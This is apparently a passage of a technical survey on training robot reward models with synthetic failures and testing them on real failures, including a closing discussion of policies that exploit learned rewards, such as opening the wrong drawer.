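Simulated robots performed five rollouts at each of 20 noise levels. Features that are more common in the noisier rollouts are probably bad, and features that are equally common at every level probably don't matter.

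The ranking is only useful if more noise leads to worse performance. Brown and colleagues checked this on two simulated walking robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained policies. Average performance fell almost steadily as they added noise, until it matched random behaviour.

D-REX's policies beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, their average return (the total true reward) was 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 2,072, compared with 1,168. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. These figures are from the best of three training runs. An existing imitation method did better than D-REX on Hopper, with 2,700.

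A noisy player also tends to lose early, so a reward model could fit much of the ranking just by rewarding survival. Brown and colleagues therefore trained policies for comparison with a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX outperformed these policies in every game except Pong.

### How much worse is a noisier rollout?

Ranking by noise records that a rollout with 50% noise is worse than one with 1%, but not how much worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, worked out what this does to the scores. Suppose three rollouts, from least to most noisy, have total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we hold r₁ and r₃ fixed, the part of the preference loss that depends on r₂ is

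log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

Its derivative is zero when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, which gives

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

The loss pushes the middle rollout's total score to halfway between the other two, whatever its noise level. With noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, it pushes the nearly perfect 1% rollout down to the midpoint. In practice the effect is weaker, because a network that scores individual states can't set each rollout's total independently.

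They then measured the real relationship on five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. Performance typically followed an S-shaped curve, with the steep part in a different place for each task. A sigmoid function describes this shape:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, x₀ is the noise level at the middle of the drop, k sets the drop's steepness, and c and y₀ set the scale. With c = 1, y₀ = 0, x₀ = 0.3 and k = −20, performance is 0.98 at 10% noise, 0.50 at 30% and 0.02 at 50%. On average, fitted sigmoids explained 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

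Fitting the curve requires a measure of performance, and the true reward is unknown. Their method, SSRR, gets a rough substitute from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations alongside a network that tries to tell the two apart, and this network also provides a first reward function. SSRR adds noise to the policy, scores the rollouts with the first reward function, and fits a sigmoid to the totals. It then trains a new reward function R by squared error:

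(Σ R(s, a) − σ(η))²

The sum runs over all the states s and actions a in a rollout, so the target determines the rollout's total but not how much each state and action contributes to it.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay also changed how they generate the rollouts. In Noisy-AIRL, the network that provides the first reward function sees noisy behaviour during its own training, so it should judge such behaviour better. They tested both changes separately on three simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant. The table gives the correlation between the learned and true rewards:

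| Source of noisy rollouts | Reward model | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Plain imitation | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, most of the gain came from better rollouts, since D-REX also did well with them. On Ant, these rollouts helped only when combined with the fitted curve.

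Policies trained with SSRR's reward earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average return, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. Both methods' results use whichever of five reward functions correlated best with the true reward, which wouldn't be available in real use.

They also taught a real robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. Because they controlled the arm by speed, they couldn't use uniformly random actions, so they added smooth random changes to the speed of each joint. The trained policy succeeded on 75% of its strokes, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

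Noise is an imprecise way to make failures, though. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) points out that the damage depends on whether the noise hits a vital state, and that noisy rollouts don't cover every kind of poor performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex settings. In the cup task, a random twitch while the arm crosses the empty table does nothing, but the same twitch during the grasp can ruin the attempt, so one rollout can succeed and another fail with the same amount of noise.

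### Random actions at any point in a demonstration

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) still uses random actions, but it labels what happens to the objects instead of the amount of noise. Its reward model is a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. At each step, the model writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives a progress score.

The method starts from successful demonstrations in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. At chosen moments, the robot takes a series of random actions. The rollout then either ends as a failure or recovers by interpolating from the disturbed state to a later state of the demonstration.

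Some failures happen late, after a successful grasp, because the disturbances can come at any point. Schroeder and colleagues divide pick-and-place failures into seven levels, from never approaching the object to failing at the final placement, and make each level about equally common.

The simulator records where everything is, so they can calculate progress from distances:

y = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to goal)

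They tune the weight β for each task and rescale y so that smaller distances mean more progress. Suppose our drawer is already open and β is 0.5:

| Moment | Gripper to cup | Cup to drawer | y | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 cm | 60 cm | 50 | 0 |
| Grasp | 0 cm | 60 cm | 30 | 0.4 |
| Halfway to the drawer | 0 cm | 30 cm | 15 | 0.7 |
| Cup dropped, rolls away | 30 cm | 50 cm | 40 | 0.2 |

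The drop in progress comes from the cup's position, so nobody has to choose a progress value for a fallen cup. Progress in the table is scaled by the range of y in a full demonstration, from 50 to 0, whereas the paper's formula uses the range in the rollout itself. Applied literally to this failure, the formula would give the halfway point a progress of 1, although the cup never reached the drawer.

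None of this works for real videos, because they don't include object positions and the scene can't be run again. Schroeder and colleagues instead reverse short stretches of these videos, and each frame keeps its original progress label, much as in ReWiND. Altogether, the robot data contain 1.2 million written explanations from about 41,000 videos.

They then used the reward model to train policies on 40 new tasks. The policies started from random actions, with no demonstrations or success signal, and succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 provided the reward and 5 when Gemini did. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND almost never produced a working policy outside Meta-World. This test is especially hard for ReWiND, which was designed to train on demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings. The definition of success is also lenient for all the methods, because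 briefly lifting an object counts even if the robot then drops it. Six of the 40 tasks used real robot arms, with one training run each.

To test whether disturbed actions add anything to edited video, Schroeder and colleagues ran an ablation that removed the failures and recoveries made with random actions but kept the reversed videos. More policies then learned to earn high scores without doing the task, for example by hovering near the target object. The researchers conclude that reversed video can't teach a model the difference between being near a handle and having moved it. That fits with every frame in the reversed videos coming from a competent execution. Because the ablation removed both failures and recoveries, it doesn't show which mattered more.

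### Disturbing one stage at a time

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, choose which kind of failure they want and disturb the stage that should produce it. A motion planner in the simulator Isaac Sim carries out each task in five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. Besides 2,303 undisturbed successes, they generated five kinds of execution:

| Outcome | Disturbance | Reward label | Episodes |
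|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The planner stops avoiding obstacles | Rises until the collision, then decays | 2,511 |
| Miss | The gripper aims beside the object | Rises until the missed grasp, then decays | 2,603 |
| Fall | The gripper rotates randomly while carrying the object | Rises until the drop, then decays | 2,295 |
| Jitter | The joints shake slightly at every step | Lower than for a smooth execution | 2,514 |
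| Recovery | The robot collides, then follows a new plan | Drops, then rises again | 255 |

The time of the cup's fall comes from the simulation, but Fang and colleagues chose how the label changes afterwards. Their steady decay is a reasonable convention, but it is the same whether the cup lands beside the drawer or rolls out of reach. The jitter label also mixes progress with quality, because a robot that finishes the task shakily scores below one that finishes it smoothly.

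Automatic checks then discard episodes in which the disturbance didn't have the intended effect. An episode counts as a miss only if the object stays almost exactly where it was, and as a fall only if the robot first held the object well above the table. Without these checks, an episode in which a badly aimed gripper still caught the object would enter the training data as a failure.

Fang and colleagues added recordings from two other simulators and from DROID, including 1,486 real failures, for a total of 26,579 episodes. They then fine-tuned a vision-language model with four billion parameters to output a progress score from the current frame and two earlier ones. When the score has just dropped, the model also outputs a word such as "miss" or "fall".

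On test episodes from the same sources, DenseReward's scores were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the best competing model, RoboReward 8B, and 0.366 for Robometer. But the competitors had no way to learn these labelling conventions, and RoboReward was built to grade whole episodes. On the real DROID videos, DenseReward's error was 0.259, well below the best competitor's 0.480 but more than three times its own error in Isaac Sim.

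Training without any failures raised the overall error from 0.081 to 0.131, so failures help the model predict such labels. Because the experiment also removed DROID's real failures, it doesn't show how much the synthetic ones contribute.

Fang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve an existing policy on a real robot, with and without DenseReward's score. Both versions also received a signal when the task was complete. In ten trials per task, adding the score raised the number of successes from six to eight at stacking cups and from four to seven at putting a ball in a basket.

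Other researchers use the same approach to train models that detect or explain failures instead of scoring progress. *AHA* (2024) trains a model to describe what went wrong, and introduces FailGen to make the failures by disturbing the key poses of simulated tasks. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) disturbs successful executions from a simulator and from a collection of real recordings.

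In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) also generate a correction for each failure. They shift or rotate the robot's pose at one stage of a simulated task, or freeze the arm for a while, and keep the result only if the task fails. They then run the task again, moving the robot to the disturbed pose and from there to a corrected one. If the task now succeeds, they add the failure and its correction to the dataset.

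Three cube-moving tasks produced 131,000 of these pairs. A model trained on them monitored three existing policies and provided corrections, which improved their performance by up to 22.6% on average in simulation.

These checks also affect which failures end up in the data. For picking up a cube, sideways shifts produced 15,870 examples and rotations only 189. The FailSafe data are also skewed toward mistakes that the robot can still correct, so they are unlikely to include a cup that has rolled off the table.

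### Failures generated by a world model

A simulator can rerun a scene, but its images look simulated. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tries to rerun scenes with realistic images by using a world model. Its system, Dream2Fix, starts from a real demonstration and changes the actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes. It can close the gripper late, close it weakly, leave it open, or move it slightly to one side. The world model, a video generator called Ctrl-World, then predicts what the camera would have seen.

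The researchers know what they changed, so they also know how to undo it. If they moved the gripper two steps to the left, the correction is to move it two steps to the right. They train a vision-language model to identify the failure and output this correction.

The generated videos aren't always believable, so Li and colleagues checked whether the attempt really fails, whether objects keep their shape, and whether the robot's visible motion matches its commands. They discarded 41.9% of the videos and kept more than 120,000. They also used only four kinds of failure, which current world models can produce reliably. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines a related weakness, that robot world models can be insensitive to failure. Such a model might show the cup rising with the gripper even though the gripper never closed.

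The training transfers to real robots, but the corrections score much lower on real executions than on generated videos. They scored 0.813 out of 1 on generated test videos, where GPT-4o, the best of the other models, scored 0.197. On 100 real executions, they scored 0.472, compared with 0.374 for Gemini 3 Flash. A robot that carried out the corrections recovered from 46% of the failures in the real test set, compared with 36% using Gemini's corrections.

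The trained model did less well at judging whether an execution had succeeded at all. It judged 82% of the real executions correctly, compared with 93% for the model it started from. It may not have become worse at this, though. Li and colleagues describe the set as a failure test set, and if most of the executions in it are failures, a model that calls nearly everything a failure will score well.

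### Learning the disturbance instead of the failure

Liang and colleagues object in their survey that a reward model may learn the artefacts of a perturbation instead of the failure it causes. They add that failures made in a simulator inherit the simulator's appearance, physics and list of possible failures.

D-REX is especially vulnerable to the first problem because it labels rollouts by how much noise was added to the actions. A scorer that only measured how jerky the movement was could rank the training rollouts almost perfectly. Brown and colleagues' best evidence that D-REX learns more than jerkiness is a test on rollouts without added noise, from policies trained for longer than the demonstrator. Jerkiness would be little help in ranking these rollouts, yet D-REX's scores followed the true returns fairly well on most tasks.

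SOLE-R1's labels address this more directly, because the progress target rises if a burst of random actions happens to push the gripper toward the cup. A model that lowers its score at every sudden movement will then be wrong. The recoveries also help, because they show a disturbance followed by progress. Only 2% of DenseReward's Isaac Sim episodes are recoveries. In its jitter episodes, shaky executions have lower targets, so a model trained on them benefits from detecting shakiness.

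The simulator's look is harder to rule out as a cue. In SOLE-R1's progress data, robots drop things only in simulated scenes, and real videos show lost progress only when played backward, so a model could learn a separate rule for each kind of image. Schroeder and colleagues trained successful policies in simulators other than RoboCasa, so the model doesn't depend on the look of one simulator. But this is weaker evidence about how the model handles drops in real videos.

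Dream2Fix avoids the look of a simulator, but if its successes are camera recordings and its failures are generated, a model could separate them by spotting generated video. Li and colleagues found that the mismatch between visible and commanded motion was about twice as large in the generated failures as in real demonstrations, and that unusually fast joint movements were about twice as common. They consider these differences moderate.

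All these methods are limited by their list of possible failures. Most of the disturbances change how the robot moves, not what it is trying to do. A policy that misunderstands "put the cup in the drawer" might pick up the spoon and put it away without a collision, slip or twitch. *AHA* reports that its model's explanations stay close to the failure types in its training data. The paper suggests collecting the mistakes that large pretrained policies make on their own in simulation.

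## Do synthetic failures match the failures robots really make?

Robots often fail by, for example, missing a cup by a centimetre, knocking it over and carrying on as if they were holding it. They rarely fail by performing a task in reverse, which is what a synthetic failure made by playing a demonstration backward shows. Synthetic negatives are useful only if a reward model trained on them also gives low scores to failures like the missed cup. There is a general argument that it may not, and several groups have now tested reward models on failures that were not made by editing videos.

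### Why training may not cover real failures

The training loss is an average over the training videos, so it only constrains a model's scores for behaviour that resembles them. Suppose two models give identical scores to the cup recording and to every edited copy of it. Their losses are equal, so training doesn't favour the one that gives real failures lower scores. When a robot drops the cup on the floor and moves its empty gripper over the drawer, one model may output 0.7 because the arm is in the right place, while the other outputs 0.2 because the cup is on the floor.

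Edited successes also stay close to the states the demonstrator visited. Rewinding, reordering, clipping and changing the instruction produce no new frames, so every frame in the edited cup clips comes from a successful demonstration. Perturbation does take the robot to new states, but only those the chosen disturbances lead to.

A policy's own errors take it into states the demonstrator never visited. Policies run in a closed loop, so each action depends on what the robot sees after the previous one. If the gripper nudges the cup, the next image shows a tilted cup, which no demonstration contains. The policy hasn't learned what to do there, so another error becomes more likely. Even a policy with only a 2% chance of leaving familiar states at each step has just a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of staying in them for 50 steps.

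The scores for many real failures therefore depend on how the model generalizes. Tian and colleagues go further and write that perturbed successes "cannot faithfully represent closed-loop failure modes", which they consider the dominant kind of failure in real use.

The argument supports the weaker conclusion better than the stronger one. What counts as similar to the training data depends on the network. A pretrained image encoder may have been trained on many images of cups on floors, even if the reward model's training videos show none. Many real failures also stay within familiar states. A robot that opens the drawer and then freezes looks much like a demonstration with a repeated frame, and one that puts away the spoon instead of the cup may look like a good demonstration of another task.

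Training on rewound clips also helped Zhang and colleagues' model rank policy rollouts in Meta-World, which is some direct evidence of generalization. But those policies were learning from scratch, and such policies often never get near the goal. A policy that has already copied many demonstrations may fail later and less obviously, so a reward model that recognizes the first kind of failure won't necessarily recognize the second.

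### When an incidental cue does the work

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when its training data covers the right states. It can rely on an irrelevant feature that happens to separate good executions from bad ones in that data, a problem researchers call causal confusion.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in three simulated tasks, before most of today's video reward models existed. They added different amounts of noise to an expert policy and compared pairs of the resulting runs by their true reward. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

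| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Policy success, learned reward | Policy success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards ranked new pairs of noisy executions almost perfectly, but two of the three policies trained on those rewards nearly always failed. The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the competent ones, so the policy training didn't cause the failures. In the reaching task, the failing policy earned a learned reward of 45 and the competent one 3.

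For example, in the feeding task the robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and most of the training executions approached from the front. If the spoon starts 20 cm in front of the mouth, its signed distance is +20 cm at the start, 0 at the mouth and −20 cm behind the head. Only the absolute distance matters for feeding, but both distances shrink as the spoon approaches from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

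In the reaching task, the model correctly gave a low score to an arm that folded up without touching the target, but it gave a high score when a policy folded the arm and also spun it very fast. Joint angles and joint speeds don't affect the true reward, and removing them from the model's input greatly improved the resulting policy.

These bad executions came from disturbed actions and had correct labels, so correct labeling doesn't ensure that synthetic negatives made by perturbation will remove a misleading cue. Failures from a policy's own learning may not remove it either. When Tien and colleagues took the weaker executions from earlier stages of training instead of adding noise, the results were similar or worse.

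Editing a video can add further cues, such as the visible cuts in a shuffled clip or the retreating arm in a rewound one. A model that relies on such a cue will do very well on new synthetic negatives made with the same edit. A high score on that test would mean as little as the 97% in the table. The size of the effect may differ for current reward models, because Tien and colleagues' models learned from short lists of positions, speeds and forces, and had no pretrained knowledge of what feeding someone looks like.

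### Human rankings of real rollouts

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgements of real rollouts from RoboArena. The rollouts came from pretrained policies running in closed loop, so the failures occurred naturally. In each of 723 tasks, the robot made two to six attempts from similar starting conditions, and a human evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

The reward model's score for a rollout is the sum of its frame scores. Tian and colleagues took every pair of rollouts to which the evaluator had given different scores and checked whether the model put them in the same order. If a task c has P_c such pairs and the model gets a share D_c of them wrong, its accuracy over all tasks is

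1 − Σ (P_c × D_c) / Σ P_c

Suppose an evaluator scores three attempts at our cup task 100, 60 and 0, and the model's totals are 5.5, 6.0 and 2.0. The model orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 0.67. Guessing would average 0.5.

They sorted the tasks into seven types, which they regard as increasingly complex: picking and placing (427 tasks), pushing and pulling (32), opening and closing (72), stacking (47), reorienting (68), pouring (30) and using tools (47). The models were ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge how much progress a robot makes between two moments.

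The three models had accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 0.60s on reorienting and pouring. It was 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, so at least one model did little better than guessing there.

This doesn't show that synthetic negatives are at fault, because only ReWiND had trained on rewound videos. GVL involves no reward training and Robo-Dopamine learned from different labels, yet both got worse in the same way, so rewinding can't be the common cause. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of real failures, and they found that adding some to GVL's prompt helped. The later task types may also just be harder to judge.

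ReWiND was at a particular disadvantage because Tian and colleagues trained it on Open X-Embodiment alone, without demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking test, leaving out such demonstrations had already cut ReWiND's correlation from 0.82 to 0.18. We would therefore expect poor results on RoboArena whether or not rewinding works. Tian and colleagues also didn't test a version of ReWiND without rewinding, so we can't tell whether the rewound clips helped or hurt.

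The measure itself has two weaknesses. A pair of rollouts that an evaluator scores 60 and 55 counts as much as a pair with one success and one failure, although a second evaluator might have ranked the close pair the other way round. Such close scores may be more common in tool use, where much depends on the quality of the movement. Adding up frame scores also favours long videos. A perfect ten-frame success totals 5.5, but a 20-frame video in which the robot's score stays at 0.3 totals 6.0, so the comparison is fair only between videos with the same number of frames.

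Individual cases show more clearly what synthetic negatives leave out. In one of Tian and colleagues' own recordings, a robot has to lift a lid with both hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, yet all three models give high scores. Rewinding a clean execution would not have taught a model to recognize this failure, because the lid would travel back along its path without touching the bowl. The lid still gets closer to the table despite the collision, so a model that has only learned to measure progress would not be expected to lower its score.

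In a pouring task, the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising even as nuts spilled beside the plate. Rewinding a video of successful pouring would not produce an example of this failure, because no nuts spill in the original video.

Tian and colleagues say that people can judge these rollouts accurately without force, touch or sound, which suggests that the lack of these signals in camera footage isn't the problem.

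### Natural failures in RRM-Bench-1K

The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, which tests whether a model's score falls at the right moments. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. The policies ran in closed loop, so these failures are natural too. Many videos show the same execution from different cameras, so there are far fewer executions than videos.

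Annotators marked every completed step, failed attempt and loss of progress, and a program turned the marks into a score over time. The score drops when the robot undoes earlier progress.

The benchmark also groups some of the videos into four contrast suites. Each suite separates real success from something that usually comes with it.

| Suite | What goes wrong | How it might look in the cup task | Closest synthetic negative |
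|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The motion looks right but has no effect | The gripper closes on air and moves to the drawer | A disturbed grasp |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot uses the wrong object, place or order | The spoon goes into the drawer | A changed instruction or a stage shuffle |
| Persistence/Reversal | The robot loses something it had achieved | The arm drags the cup back out | A rewound video |
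| Visibility | The camera doesn't show the decisive evidence | The camera can't see into the drawer | None |

Even the closest synthetic failure can be a poor match for a real one. In one of the benchmark's executions, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the whole shelf over. Rewinding a successful recording would instead show the robot taking the books off in an orderly way.

The main test samples each video once per second and compares the direction of the model's score with the direction of the label. The label changes 17,381 times, and 1,702 of these changes are falls. Recall is the share of the real falls that the model detects. Precision is the share of its predicted falls that are real. F1 combines the two:

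F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Robometer's recall is 0.263 and its precision is 0.181, so its F1 is 0.214. For every 100 real falls, it detects about 26 and raises about 119 false alarms. For comparison, a model that always predicted a fall would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.098 and an F1 of 0.178.

The next table compares Robometer with two other models from earlier sections and with VLAC-Cut, a vision-language model trained on real robot videos with annotated failures and recoveries.

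| Model | Failures or lost progress in its training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | New instructions, clipped videos, some real rollouts | 0.044 | 0.209 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | Rewound videos, other tasks, failed attempts | 0.263 | 0.181 | 0.214 |
| SOLE-R1 | Random actions in a simulator, reversed real videos | 0.492 | 0.146 | 0.225 |
| VLAC-Cut | Real failures and recoveries | 0.268 | 0.276 | 0.272 |

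VLAC-Cut has the highest F1 of any specialized model that sees only one camera view. This fits the idea that real failures are better training data than synthetic ones, but its advantage over Robometer is almost entirely in precision. SOLE-R1 detects nearly twice as many falls as either model but also gives many more false alarms. It predicts a fall in 31% of cases where the label rises, compared with 8% for VLAC-Cut.

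We can't attribute these differences to the training data, because the models also differ in size, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, and in how much of each video they see. VLAC-Cut receives two frames per second. Robometer receives eight frames spread over the whole video, and the benchmark interpolates the scores in between, so Robometer can easily miss a brief fall. RoboReward's five grades hide small changes. ReWiND wasn't among the 27 evaluators, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about the method that made rewinding well known.

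Model size doesn't seem to be the main problem, since larger models did about as well as smaller ones from the same family. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had the highest F1 with a single camera, at 0.366. It raised few false alarms but missed three-quarters of the falls.

Part of the low recall comes from how the labels work. In 863 cases, about half the total, the label's value falls at the end of a failed attempt. This happens because the labelling program gives the robot some credit during an attempt and removes it when the attempt fails. A cautious model that gave no credit for trying would have none to remove, but the test would count this as a missed fall.

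### Which failures the models notice

The other half of the falls have several causes. In 704 cases the robot had dropped an object or failed to release it. In 66 it lost something it had already achieved, in 54 it put an object in the wrong place, and in 15 it completed an action that had no effect.

Robometer detected 55% of the 66 lost achievements, VLAC-Cut detected 15%, and RoboReward detected none. Robometer predicts a fall only about 15% of the time overall, so random guessing would not explain its 55%. A lost achievement is the kind of failure that rewinding imitates best, because the scene returns to something like an earlier stage. The result is what we would expect if rewinding teaches a model to recognize real reversals.

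This evidence is weak, though. The 66 falls come from just seven executions, so one or two unusual videos could change the figure a lot. Robometer was also trained on failed attempts, and the benchmark doesn't include a version without rewinding.

Robometer did best on falls that followed a wrong placement, which are rare in the benchmark, detecting about a third of them. Its recall on the other falls works out to about 25%. Nearly all of those falls came from failed attempts or drops, which together account for 92% of the falls in the benchmark.

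A reward model can be useful without detecting when a failure happens, as long as it gives the failed execution a low final score. Liang and colleagues tested this on 34 failed executions from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites, counting how often the final score was at least as high as the median for completed executions of the same task. This happened for half of the failures with VLAC-Cut and 9% with Robometer. When they ranked all the executions by Robometer's final score, every one in the top tenth was a complete success, compared with 47% in a random selection.

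Robometer separates finished from unfinished executions quite well, even though its training included many synthetic failures and its frame-by-frame scores miss most setbacks. It is a reasonable choice for filtering a dataset. VLAC-Cut has a better F1 on falls than Robometer but gives far more credit to failed executions.

The Visibility suite tests how evaluators handle hidden evidence, which none of the usual synthetic negatives teaches. Liang and colleagues compared views that show the decisive evidence with views that hide some or all of it. Hiding evidence made 24 of the 26 evaluators worse at telling rising from falling progress. None of the evaluators can report that it doesn't have enough evidence. This gives some support to the view that missing information limits these models, in addition to a lack of failures in the training data. In our cup task, if the camera view doesn't show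 the inside of the drawer, the model can't determine whether the cup is there, however many failures it has trained on.

### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Many papers report how well a model's scores correlate with the order of the frames in successful videos, a measure usually called value-order correlation (VOC). The benchmark *RoboValue* uses Spearman's rank correlation, while Liang and colleagues use Pearson's, which also measures how close the scores come to a straight line. The elapsed-time scorer gets a perfect 1.000 on both because its scores are the elapsed times divided by a constant.

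A low VOC is still a bad sign, because it means the model can't track progress even in a successful execution. But a model can get a high VOC by tracking either task progress or elapsed time, since both increase throughout every successful video.

In Liang and colleagues' results, RoboReward has a VOC of 0.807, one of the highest among the specialized models, but the lowest F1 on falls. They also compared every pair of 18 specialized models. In 52 of the 153 pairs, the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1.

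In the video of the falling shelf, for example, the score from the three-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine dropped when the shelf went over, even though the model's VOC is only 0.324. VLAC-Cut has a VOC of 0.695, but its score ended higher than it was before the accident.

Robometer still has this problem, even though it was trained on rewound videos. Its VOC is 0.832. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 executions in which the robot lost progress or didn't finish. In 75% of them, Robometer's scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the label. The two correlations were usually similar, however, so the scores didn't simply track elapsed time.

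### Reversed playback and staged failures

*RoboValue* lets researchers compare how a model responds to reversed video and to errors in video played forward. It covers 35 two-armed tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 on real robots, with 2,792 test recordings.

For reversed video it uses Cycle-VOC, which plays a successful recording forward and then backward. The scores should rise with time in the first half and fall in the second. A clock's scores always rise, so it gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which average to zero. Cycle-VOC can therefore reveal models that VOC overrates. TOPReward, for example, uses as its score the probability that an off-the-shelf vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. Its 32-billion-parameter version has a VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of 0.25.

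For errors that run forward, human operators steered the robots into a mistake and then did one of three things:

- They carried on without correcting it. The score should fall at the mistake and not rise while the error continues.
- They corrected it. The score should fall at the mistake, then rise during the correction and again once the correction has worked.
- They tried to correct it and failed. The score should fall, rise during the attempt, and fall again when the attempt fails.

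A model passes a recording only if its score moves in the right direction in every stage. If each direction were a coin flip, the model would pass a quarter of the recordings of the first kind and an eighth of each of the other kinds, or about 17% overall.

| Model | Cycle-VOC | Score falls at the initial mistake | Passes every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.89 | 49–57% | 25% |
| RoboFAC | 0.37 | 66–72% | 34% |
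| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 54–66% | 33% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B | 0.94 | 69–74% | 39% |

The ranges in the third column cover the three kinds of recording. Unlike the others, Robo-Dopamine also received one successful demonstration of each task.

Robometer is the most relevant case because it was trained on rewound videos. It responds very well to reversed playback, but when an operator made a real mistake, its score fell only about half the time, as often as a score drifting at random would. This is the clearest sign so far that a model that detects reversed video well won't necessarily detect failures that run forward.

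Some of the gap between the two tests could come from the size of the event rather than its direction in time, though. The backward half of a Cycle-VOC video lasts as long as the whole task, which gives the model plenty of time to respond, while a fumbled grasp may be over in a second or two. The reversed video also undoes every step, but a single mistake may change very little in the picture.

RoboFAC was trained on failures that its developers generated in a simulator. Unlike Robometer, it does poorly on reversed playback, but it more often lowers its score at a real mistake. That would fit the view that executed failures resemble real ones more closely than rewound video does. But RoboFAC also lowers its score when nothing has gone wrong. Its VOC on successful recordings is only 0.20, and in one example its largest drop came during normal execution, well before the mistake. Its score rose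 after successful corrections only 53% of the time, compared with 80% for Robometer.

Robo-Dopamine 2.0 does well on both tests, so a model can have both skills. The survey by Liang and colleagues lists synthetic negatives among the model's training data, and *RoboValue* attributes its results to training on failures and recoveries. Neither paper separates the contributions of the two. Even Robo-Dopamine 2.0 passes fewer than four in ten recordings. A frequent problem is that its score rises again after a failed correction, while the object is still in the wrong place.

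The operators in *RoboValue* made these mistakes on purpose, one at a time and with a clear beginning. When a policy fails on its own, it may make a second error before the first has clearly ended, or drift so gradually that no single frame marks the start.

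## What happens when a policy is trained against such a reward?

A policy in training moves toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If the model overrates one rare kind of failure, the policy can learn to produce that failure repeatedly. The same error will hardly affect a ranking test on recorded videos, because the videos are fixed and few of them show that failure.

Sometimes the damage is obvious, as in Tien and colleagues' reaching task, where the trained policy usually failed. *CriticHack*, by Luo and colleagues, describes a case that is harder to notice because the policy's success rate goes up.

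### Opening the wrong drawer

A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure if the robot fails and also pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. They read the drawer positions from the simulator, so these counts don't depend on any reward model.

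The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded 17.2% of the time, with 14.1% wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for 5,040 episodes per run and kept the reward models frozen. The policy received one reward at the end of each episode, either Robometer's probability of success at the last frame or RoboReward-8B's expected grade, rescaled from 0 to 1. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

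| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The small rise in the control runs could be due to chance. All the runs used the same task, starting policy and training algorithm, so the extra wrong-object failures come from the learned rewards.

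Someone who watched only the success rate would think that training with Robometer was going well. A standard accuracy check would also look good. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But in 352 of the 424 failures, the robot had opened neither drawer far enough to count. Robometer scored successes above these failures 91.4% of the time, and above the 72 wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

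(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 = 0.85

### Which outcomes become more common

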